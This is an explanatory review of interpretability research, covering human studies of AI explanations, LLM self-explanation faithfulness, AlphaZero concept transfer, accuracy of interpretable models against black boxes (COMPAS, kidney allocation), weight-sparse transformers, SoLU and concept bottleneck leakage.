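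The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation that argued for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not. This explanation made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one, which is hard on a logic question with four options.

As in the study of students, people liked explanations that did not help them. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw adaptive explanations by an expert found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

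### Language models that explain their own answers

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a test of whether a language model's written explanation of an answer helps people predict how it will answer altered questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation was misleading, even though the original answer was right. Chen and colleagues call an explanation precise if the model's later answers match what readers infer from it. They found that the explanations had low precision, and that more plausible explanations were not more precise.

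Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, studied longer outputs. They found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarize news, but left much more room for improvement when it gave medical suggestions. They suggest that testing explanations by whether people can predict the model's outputs may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

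*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain that could be due to chance.

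Results depended on how the researchers altered the question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added background facts, and from 36% to 40% when they reversed one of the question's assumptions, which was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so people might do better or worse with explanations from current models.

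Tests with people are slow, so researchers often have another language model make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's study, these AI judges gained about 15 to 30 points from explanations, far more than the volunteers did. But the AI judges agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so their gains are poor evidence about people.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues identified another problem with AI judges. They asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts, chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. On several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs. It could often predict the classifier's labels by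 doing the classification task itself. Adding explanations usually changed little, and helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

An obvious remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the judge has to learn what each label means from the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tested a fake explanation that gave only the category's real name. It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

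People can take the first of these shortcuts too, by answering a question themselves and assuming the model will agree. Hase and Bansal's students could not score well that way, because the network was wrong on half the cases. A study that doesn't balance its cases like this may measure how well people know the subject.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In most of these experiments, an explanation had to improve a decision within minutes. By contrast, the four grandmasters who solved AlphaZero's puzzles learned something they could use again. The study's first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes all four as among the best in the world. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

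AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before choosing a move. To find ideas worth teaching, the researchers compared the network's activations along the line of play it preferred with those along weaker lines. They looked for a direction v, involving as few neurons as possible, such that

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on a weaker line)

at every step. Such a direction might represent an idea that motivates the plan. They kept directions that passed two further tests. One was whether examples of the idea helped another AI program learn to play similar positions. The other was whether the idea contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between people.

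The grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated each idea, along with AlphaZero's moves in them. In one position, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin regrouping slowly on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

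After studying such examples, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The test was demanding because these players already knew almost everything people know about chess. It was also a kind of forward simulation, since the correct answer was the move AlphaZero would choose. Predicting what a network will do usually has no value by itself, but AlphaZero plays better than any person, so a player who predicts its moves also plays better chess.

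Four players are too few to estimate how much a typical grandmaster would learn. The researchers used different puzzles before and after the lessons, so part of any gain could come from easier puzzles or from practice with the format. Some attempts at learning also failed. In chess, a strong program can check whether a surprising plan works, but a doctor who learned a surprising idea from a diagnostic network would need evidence from patients before using it.

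### Trust that fits a model's reliability

In these experiments, models that were easier to simulate were not always more useful. People predicted a model's output much better when they saw a two-input formula, but explanations of more complex models improved their predictions only slightly or unreliably. Seeing the two-input formula did not help people price apartments more accurately, while the grandmasters learned something useful from a network that nobody could simulate by hand.

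Well-placed trust means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can justify checking a model less often, but this holds only if people check less in the cases where the model is right. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right, and Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much more confidence than accuracy. Both results suggest that a convincing explanation can make people trust a model more than they should.

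The participants may explain part of this. Most were ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars, and the apartment study paid a flat fee, so its participants had little incentive to study the formula. Low effort is a less likely cause, though, because Bansal and colleagues paid for accuracy and still found no benefit from explanations. Lack of expertise is harder to rule out. An estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and a doctor who uses the same scorecard for years has far longer to learn its faults than someone who prices twelve apartments. But expertise doesn't guarantee good oversight, since doctors corrected only a little of the bias in the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

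Some simpler measures look more promising. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, warning them about unusual cases and keeping the formula hidden until they ask for it. In the reviews experiment, showing people the AI's confidence was enough for them to do better than both the AI alone and their own unaided results. The researchers had first used held-back reviews to adjust the confidence scores so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time.

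That adjustment works only while new cases resemble the old ones. A chest X-ray network that relies on which hospital an image came from could stay just as confident at a new hospital where that clue no longer works, which would mislead a radiologist. An explanation that exposed the clue might help, but none of these experiments tested that situation.

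## Accuracy of interpretable models compared with black boxes

The apartment experiments compared visible and hidden versions of the same models, so showing the formula did not make the models less accurate. Replacing a neural network with a short formula, however, may make predictions worse. The loss in accuracy is usually small and sometimes zero on tables of data, but on images, speech and text no short model is nearly as accurate as a network.

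### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

Breiman (2001) gave the best-known statement of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness in its choice of tests. The table shows error rates on new cases for six of his ten datasets.

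| Dataset | Inputs | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 9 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The forest was more accurate on all ten datasets, and Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model later. But the forest's lead was only about one percentage point on diabetes, compared with eleven on digits. That fits the argument that noise narrows the accuracy gap between simple and complex models, since diabetes is much harder to predict from a few measurements than a digit is from its image. The glass data fit less well, because both error rates are high and the gap is still large. But there are only 214 samples of six types of glass, so the errors may come more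 from a shortage of data than from noise.

The single trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that Breiman helped to invent. CART chooses one test at a time and never checks whether a different first test would have led to a better tree. Suppose the task is to predict whether exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and each is independently on half the time. Testing either input first leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, so CART scores x1 and x2 no higher than an irrelevant input, even though a tree that tests both is always right. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the weakness of CART for a weakness of trees. Modern programs can search for trees that are both small and accurate, and often find them within minutes.

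DARPA (2025), a research agency of the US Defense Department, illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and explainability with a chart it used in 2016 to invite research proposals on explainable AI. The chart shows neural networks as accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees as the reverse. It was not based on data. DARPA's slide labels one axis "Explainability (notional)", and Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also call the graph notional. Rudin objects that neither axis has units, and questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a deep network from 2018.

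### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin claims that on tabular data with carefully prepared columns, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models, such as neural networks and boosted trees, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression. The claim does not extend to other kinds of data.

Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's power grid from messy repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Correcting the data brought significant gains, and simple models made the corrections easier because power engineers could read them and point out what looked wrong. Rudin told Scallan that an earlier black box had led to repair suggestions that made no sense. A benchmark that gives every algorithm the same finished table doesn't measure this advantage. But this is one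 team's account and not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain came from readability.

Other objections concern how people use a model. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. A judge who doesn't know it was left out may assume that the score already covers it. With a readable formula, the judge could see that it was missing.

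A long questionnaire also creates more chances for typing mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule that needs three entries. A model that looks slightly better on clean test data could therefore do worse in a busy courthouse.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin had worked on many high-stakes problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, but at the time had not found one that needed a complete black box.

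Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of work. Experts have to decide what "interpretable" means in their field and prepare meaningful inputs. Finding a model that is both short and accurate can be computationally hard, and many organizations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agree with Rudin about high stakes but think the effort of building an interpretable model has to be counted, so they describe a trade-off among performance, explainability and time. More time can improve both performance and explainability, but a team with a fixed deadline may still have to choose between them. They also point out that Rudin compares carefully built interpretable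 models with black boxes that nobody has spent comparable effort explaining. They add that a team may not be able to find a good simple model in a reasonable time, even if the Rashomon set contains one.

### Short rules that match COMPAS

Predicting who will be arrested again is the best-known case in which a very short model lost nothing. On the Broward County data, Rudin reports that the following rules had about the same true and false positive rates as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is

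- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offenses.

They predict no arrest for everyone else. The list looks like something an experienced clerk might have written, but it came from a learning algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

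With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Unlike CART, CORELS finds the optimal rule list, and on this dataset it took less than a minute.

An even simpler model does about as well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a linear classifier with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, was about 67% accurate on the same Florida records, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

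These results are weaker evidence about neural networks than they might seem, because COMPAS isn't a neural network and matching its accuracy mainly shows that most of its 130 factors were unnecessary. Rudin's better evidence is that standard machine learning tools and interpretable ones are about equally accurate on this task, even when researchers vary the definition of reoffending and the type of crime. Every method is wrong about a third of the time, so the records probably don't contain much more information that a complex model could use.

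### Comparisons across many datasets

INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of nearly 100 benchmark datasets on topics such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. It reports that a more explainable model could replace a black box with no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them. On the rest, the black box was presumably more accurate.

Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 where the target was a number, such as a price, the best methods were explainable boosting machines, which are GAMs built from boosted trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Linear models came last. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, most methods had overlapping scores and there was no stable ranking. A developer who tries only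 linear regression on a pricing problem could therefore blame interpretability for a loss of accuracy that a GAM would avoid.

In the same benchmark, methods that explicitly search for a small model took significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". They limited tuning for each setting to 50 trials or 100 minutes on a single processor core, so the slowest methods might do somewhat better with more time. Because the benchmark contains no black boxes, it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

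Selbæk and Hammer compared black boxes with a GAM and a linear model on eight real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an email is spam. The average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for the GAM and 0.883 for the linear model, so the GAM closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. A GAM with terms for pairs of inputs might recover some of it, as the pneumonia model did.

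The 0.917 is an average over random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a curved boundary. A developer would try several of these and keep the best one for each dataset, so the gap in practice is probably somewhat larger than 0.017.

### From an AUC gap to missed patients

Suppose a hospital tests a black box with an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM with an AUC of 0.900 on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of an ill patient and a healthy one, the black box ranks 8.3% wrongly and the GAM 10%, so the AUC gap of 0.017 amounts to 1,530 pairs. The hospital treats everyone who scores above a cutoff, so the number of mistakes it makes with each model depends on how the scores are spread around that cutoff.

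One common assumption is that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of the same width. If their centers are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This makes d about 1.96 for the black box and 1.81 for the GAM. Suppose the hospital sets each model's cutoff so that 10% of healthy patients, or 90 people, get a false alarm. The cutoff is then 1.28 standard deviations above the healthy center, and the model detects a share Φ(d − 1.28) of the ill patients. The black box detects 75 of them and the GAM 70, so the hospital would miss five more ill patients in every thousand people it tests.

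With scores of a different shape, the GAM could come out ahead at the same AUC. Imagine that it gives every patient one of two scores, and that 90 ill and 90 healthy patients get the higher one. If ties count as half, its AUC is

(90 × 810 + ½ × (90 × 90 + 10 × 810)) / 90,000 = 0.900.

This GAM detects 90 ill patients, 15 more than the black box with bell-shaped scores, with the same 90 false alarms. The hospital therefore can't tell from AUC alone which model will miss fewer patients. It has to count missed patients and false alarms at the cutoff it plans to use.

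### Readable rules for donated kidneys

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) did this for donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* and assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake. In the United States, patients on the waiting list receive kidney offers in order of priority. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors never reached a patient, and many deteriorated during the search for a recipient. The organization handling a kidney can skip patients to place it faster, but this is unfair to those patients.

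The models estimate the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a loss of 1, and leaving the order unnecessarily has a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is therefore 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5p for leaving it. These are equal at p = 2/3, so leaving the order is better when p is below 2/3.

The interpretable system combines a CART decision tree with 80 short rules from a random forest. For each endpoint of the tree and each rule, the researchers used separate data to calculate a 99% confidence interval for p. The tree and the rules each make a recommendation only when the evidence clearly shows that p is above or below 2/3. If only one makes a recommendation, the system follows it. If neither does, or they disagree, the system passes the kidney to a human expert. In the test, the boosted-tree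 program XGBoost stood in for the expert.

The interpretable system handled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys without help. Its average cost, including the cases it passed on, was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 when XGBoost handled every case. For every 1,000 kidneys, it kept about ten more hard-to-place kidneys in the normal order than XGBoost did, and took about three more out unnecessarily. The next table shows where the extra cost arose.

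| Who made a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, interpretable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules, in agreement | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Forest rules only | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 0.202 | (XGBoost decides) |

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the forest rules made a recommendation. These cases were most common among kidneys of middling quality. They were also difficult for XGBoost, but the interpretable system's costs were 20% to 28% higher. If the system had also passed these kidneys to XGBoost, the extra cost would have fallen to about 3%, but it would have decided only 79.4% of cases itself. The kidneys in the bottom row don't add to the extra cost because XGBoost decided them either way, though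 human experts might do better or worse.

People can check readable rules, a benefit that the figures for lost performance don't include. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the system's rules with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. One of the eight takes kidneys out of the normal order if the donor had a very high level of creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, even when the kidney otherwise looks good. Recent studies suggest that such an injury doesn't necessarily shorten the time a transplant lasts.

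Doctors would still have to review the agent's advice. But the example shows a weakness in the comparison, which scores models on how well they predict which kidneys people accepted in the past. If doctors used to refuse good kidneys for an outdated reason, a black box that learned this habit perfectly would get a better score for it.

### Images, speech and text

Short models do badly on images because a single pixel means so little. On Breiman's handwritten digits, a neural network designed for the task got 5.1% wrong, against 17.1% for the single tree. Speech poses the same problem, since a recording consists of thousands of air-pressure measurements per second. Words do have meanings, but those meanings depend on the surrounding words, so a model that adds up a score for each word would probably count "not bad at all" as a complaint.

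A short model could still work if someone first turned the pixels or words into meaningful inputs. Researchers tried this for decades, and Crook and colleagues point out that the results were inadequate for image recognition and language. Networks that learned their own features then did much better. Almost anyone can recognize a handwritten 7, but it is hard to express the method as arithmetic on pixels. Even if experts could describe some of the useful features, there might be too many to program by hand, and a decision tree that used them all could be too large to read.

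The two sides disagree less about images and language than about tabular data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* accepts that complex networks dominate image and language tasks and attributes this to a lack of noise, though that explanation fits images better than text. Rudin maintains that developers can build some interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy, but these networks are still much larger than a scorecard.

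### How researchers' choices affect the results

The result depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Rudin's examples are mostly noisy records about people or old equipment, while Crook and colleagues rely on images, language and games. Selbæk and Hammer excluded tabular datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no columns, including a well-known one about credit, because they wanted to compare explanations drawn as curves. On a yes-or-no column, a curve can express no more than a single weight, so a GAM would have had less of an advantage over a linear model on those datasets. INSEAD's figure also doesn't mean that a hospital has a 70% chance of being able to do without a black box, since nobody chose the benchmark datasets to represent the decisions hospitals make.

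Uneven effort can bias a comparison toward either kind of model. The kidney study used CART, so part of its 9.1% gap may be due to an old algorithm, and a tree from a modern search might have made the gap smaller. A researcher who tried a dozen interpretable models and compared the best with one poorly tuned network would favor the interpretable models. Selbæk and Hammer tuned their black boxes separately for every split of the data. A fair comparison would tune the interpretable models the same way and report how long each side's developers spent preparing the inputs.

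The definition of "interpretable" matters as much. Billa and colleagues limited their ordinary decision trees to six levels, which allows up to 63 tests. They also counted the nearest-neighbor method as interpretable, because finding the most similar past cases and copying their outcomes is an easy procedure to understand, although no one could keep thousands of past cases in mind. In the kidney study, a model counted as interpretable if explicit rules defined its predictions, even if there were more than a hundred. A stricter limit, such as ten rules, would leave fewer models to choose from, so the best of them could not be more accurate than the best under the looser limit.

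Most of these studies judge interpretability by a model's form or size. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues instead tested how well people understood models for two real public policy problems. They checked whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well people felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because people could understand black boxes as well as supposedly interpretable models. One possible reason is that extra information about a model confuses people, as the eight-input apartment formula seems to have done.

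If that result holds more widely, giving up accuracy for a readable model may not help the model's everyday users. But a test of how well people predict a model's outputs doesn't measure whether a specialist with weeks to study the kidney rules can find the one about creatinine and judge whether it is still good medicine.

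## Networks built to be readable, and what they cost

A scorecard and a neural network differ in so many ways that a gap in accuracy between them is weak evidence of how much readability itself reduces accuracy. A cleaner test is to train two networks of the same kind, one with a constraint meant to make it easier to read, and compare their errors. Readability need not reduce accuracy, since InceptionV1 became easier to interpret after changes meant only to help it learn. But the constraint that has produced the simplest circuits in language models also makes those models very inefficient.

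### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so a person tracing the calculation can ignore it.

The models learned to predict Python code. After every training step, a program kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

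To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, another program searched for a small circuit by minimizing

task loss + λ × number of parts kept.

A part is a neuron or a channel (one of the numbers in the residual stream or an attention layer). The program deleted a part by freezing it at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 86%.

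Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted Python equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model relied on those parts.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation

Python programs put text between quotation marks, and the closing mark must be the same kind, single or double, as the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw them all. It works as follows:

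1. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and is positive for both kinds. Another classifies them, and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the detector determines which earlier token to read from, and the classifier supplies the value to copy.
3. The copied value reaches the last token, where a positive number favors a double mark and a negative number a single one.

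Attention gives each earlier token a share proportional to e^(query × key), where the query comes from the current token and the key from the earlier one. Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at four other tokens. The opening mark's share is e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%. If it is a single quotation mark with a value of −1, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the layer copies −0.97 to the last position, and the model closes the quotation with a single mark. Attribution graphs don't show how attention shares are computed.

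The two neurons and two attention channels at the center of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. Only some parts of the circuit keep the same meaning across all the training code.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. This suggests a weakness, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so studying the circuit also revealed a weakness in models that weren't built to be readable.

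These are favorable cases. The researchers picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also had other functions.

### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's loss on Python code against the average size of its circuits. When they held the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits shrank but the loss rose. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits shrank and the loss fell. A wider model offers more possible connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests that developers could therefore build larger models that are both capable and interpretable.

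The improvement requires more computing power because the computer still has to process the zeros. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Part of the problem is hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying circuits but only about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not close it, because the extra wiring takes up space.

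Size is another obstacle. The researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has thousands of times as many. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both the amount of computing required and the size limit as unsolved.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models to replace the best dense ones. They want to build sparse models as capable as 2020's GPT-3 and look for patterns that also appear in dense models. They also trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker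 effect.

### Readable circuits that may be wrong

A small circuit that does the task may still work differently from the full model. In 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. The researcher then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that did an absurd task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A circuit of about 30 parts did this correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten parts. The absurd task needed more parts, which is somewhat reassuring, but the method still found a circuit for something the model never learned, so it can also find a false circuit for a task the model did learn.

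Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example given to the pruning program had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was also 81% accurate when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. But pruning often produced circuits that failed almost completely on these same-gender sentences.

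These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The replication also mostly set deleted parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which requires the result to stay the same when a supposedly irrelevant part takes any value it has during normal use. Freezing the part at its average is an easier test to pass. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter test, the 16-fold figure measures how small a working circuit can be, which may be smaller than the one the model uses.

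### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

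A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out the rest. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀).

The "inverse" is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.9. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

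| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are zero. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest measure, the share of weights that can be explained is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. The exact percentages are less certain than the order of the four models, which stayed the same when a different language model wrote the rules, while the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

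A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what the weight does. It also refers only to nearby words, so it would miss a weight whose role depends on something earlier, such as whether a quotation is still open. Some of the 85% of weights that failed the test in OpenAI's model may therefore have a simple role that the test couldn't detect.

### Making neurons compete

A much cheaper idea came from Anthropic in 2022. Its researchers left the connections alone and replaced each neuron's nonlinear function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

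SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Here x is the list of a layer's activations, and softmax converts it into shares that add up to 1, with larger activations getting larger shares. If one neuron has an activation of 4 and three others have 0, the first is reduced only to 3.79. If four neurons each have an activation of 1, each falls to 0.25. The function therefore preserves a concept represented by one neuron better than a concept spread across several.

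Raters looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They quickly found a plausible meaning for 60% of neurons in the SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. They judged 600 neurons in models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, far larger than any weight-sparse model.

SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a step that rescales the activations afterwards. But rescaling can make small activations large again, so concepts spread across many neurons may still reach later layers. The raters would have missed these concepts because they saw only text with strong activations. The researchers themselves suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others. If so, the ratings overstate how much readability SoLU added without hurting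 performance.

### Rules for small networks on tables

Boosted trees and readable models already do well on tables of data, so a network has to offer both accuracy and a short explanation. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains an ordinary network, then trains a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. The prediction is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, and a separate program looks for a rule that describes each feature.

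XNNTab and an ordinary network both averaged a macro F1 of 0.81 across seven public datasets, so making the network readable did not measurably lower its score. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every category equal weight. Boosted trees did slightly better at 0.83, while a decision tree averaged 0.76 and logistic regression 0.58.

It is less clear how readable the networks became. An average prediction used about three features on spam emails, but 115 on a dataset about forest types. The rules also describe the features only partially. One feature in a network that predicts income has the rule "capital gains above $34,569", which covers 73% of the people who strongly activate it. The final sum is transparent, but the rule is a post-hoc explanation because the network doesn't use it to compute anything. For some features, the program found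 no rule.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model bases its answers on concepts that people choose before training. One network scores the input on each concept, and a simple second step, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into the answer. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "curved beak" and predict the species from these scores alone. Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any scores that are wrong.

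The list of concepts limits the model's accuracy. If two species match on every listed concept, nothing after the bottleneck can tell them apart. Developers can represent each concept with several numbers instead of a single score, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this may make the model less interpretable, because the extra numbers leave more room for information other than the concept.

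Even a single score can carry hidden information, a problem called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Suppose the model assigns 0.91 to players on one team and 0.93 to players on another. A reader would take both scores to mean "young", but the model's last step can separate the teams by computing 100 × (score − 0.92), which is −1 for the first team and +1 for the second.

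*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model with graded concept scores was still highly accurate. When each score had to be yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected from guessing between two possible answers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. It reports strong leakage in an existing design that gets its concept scores from another AI model instead of from people.

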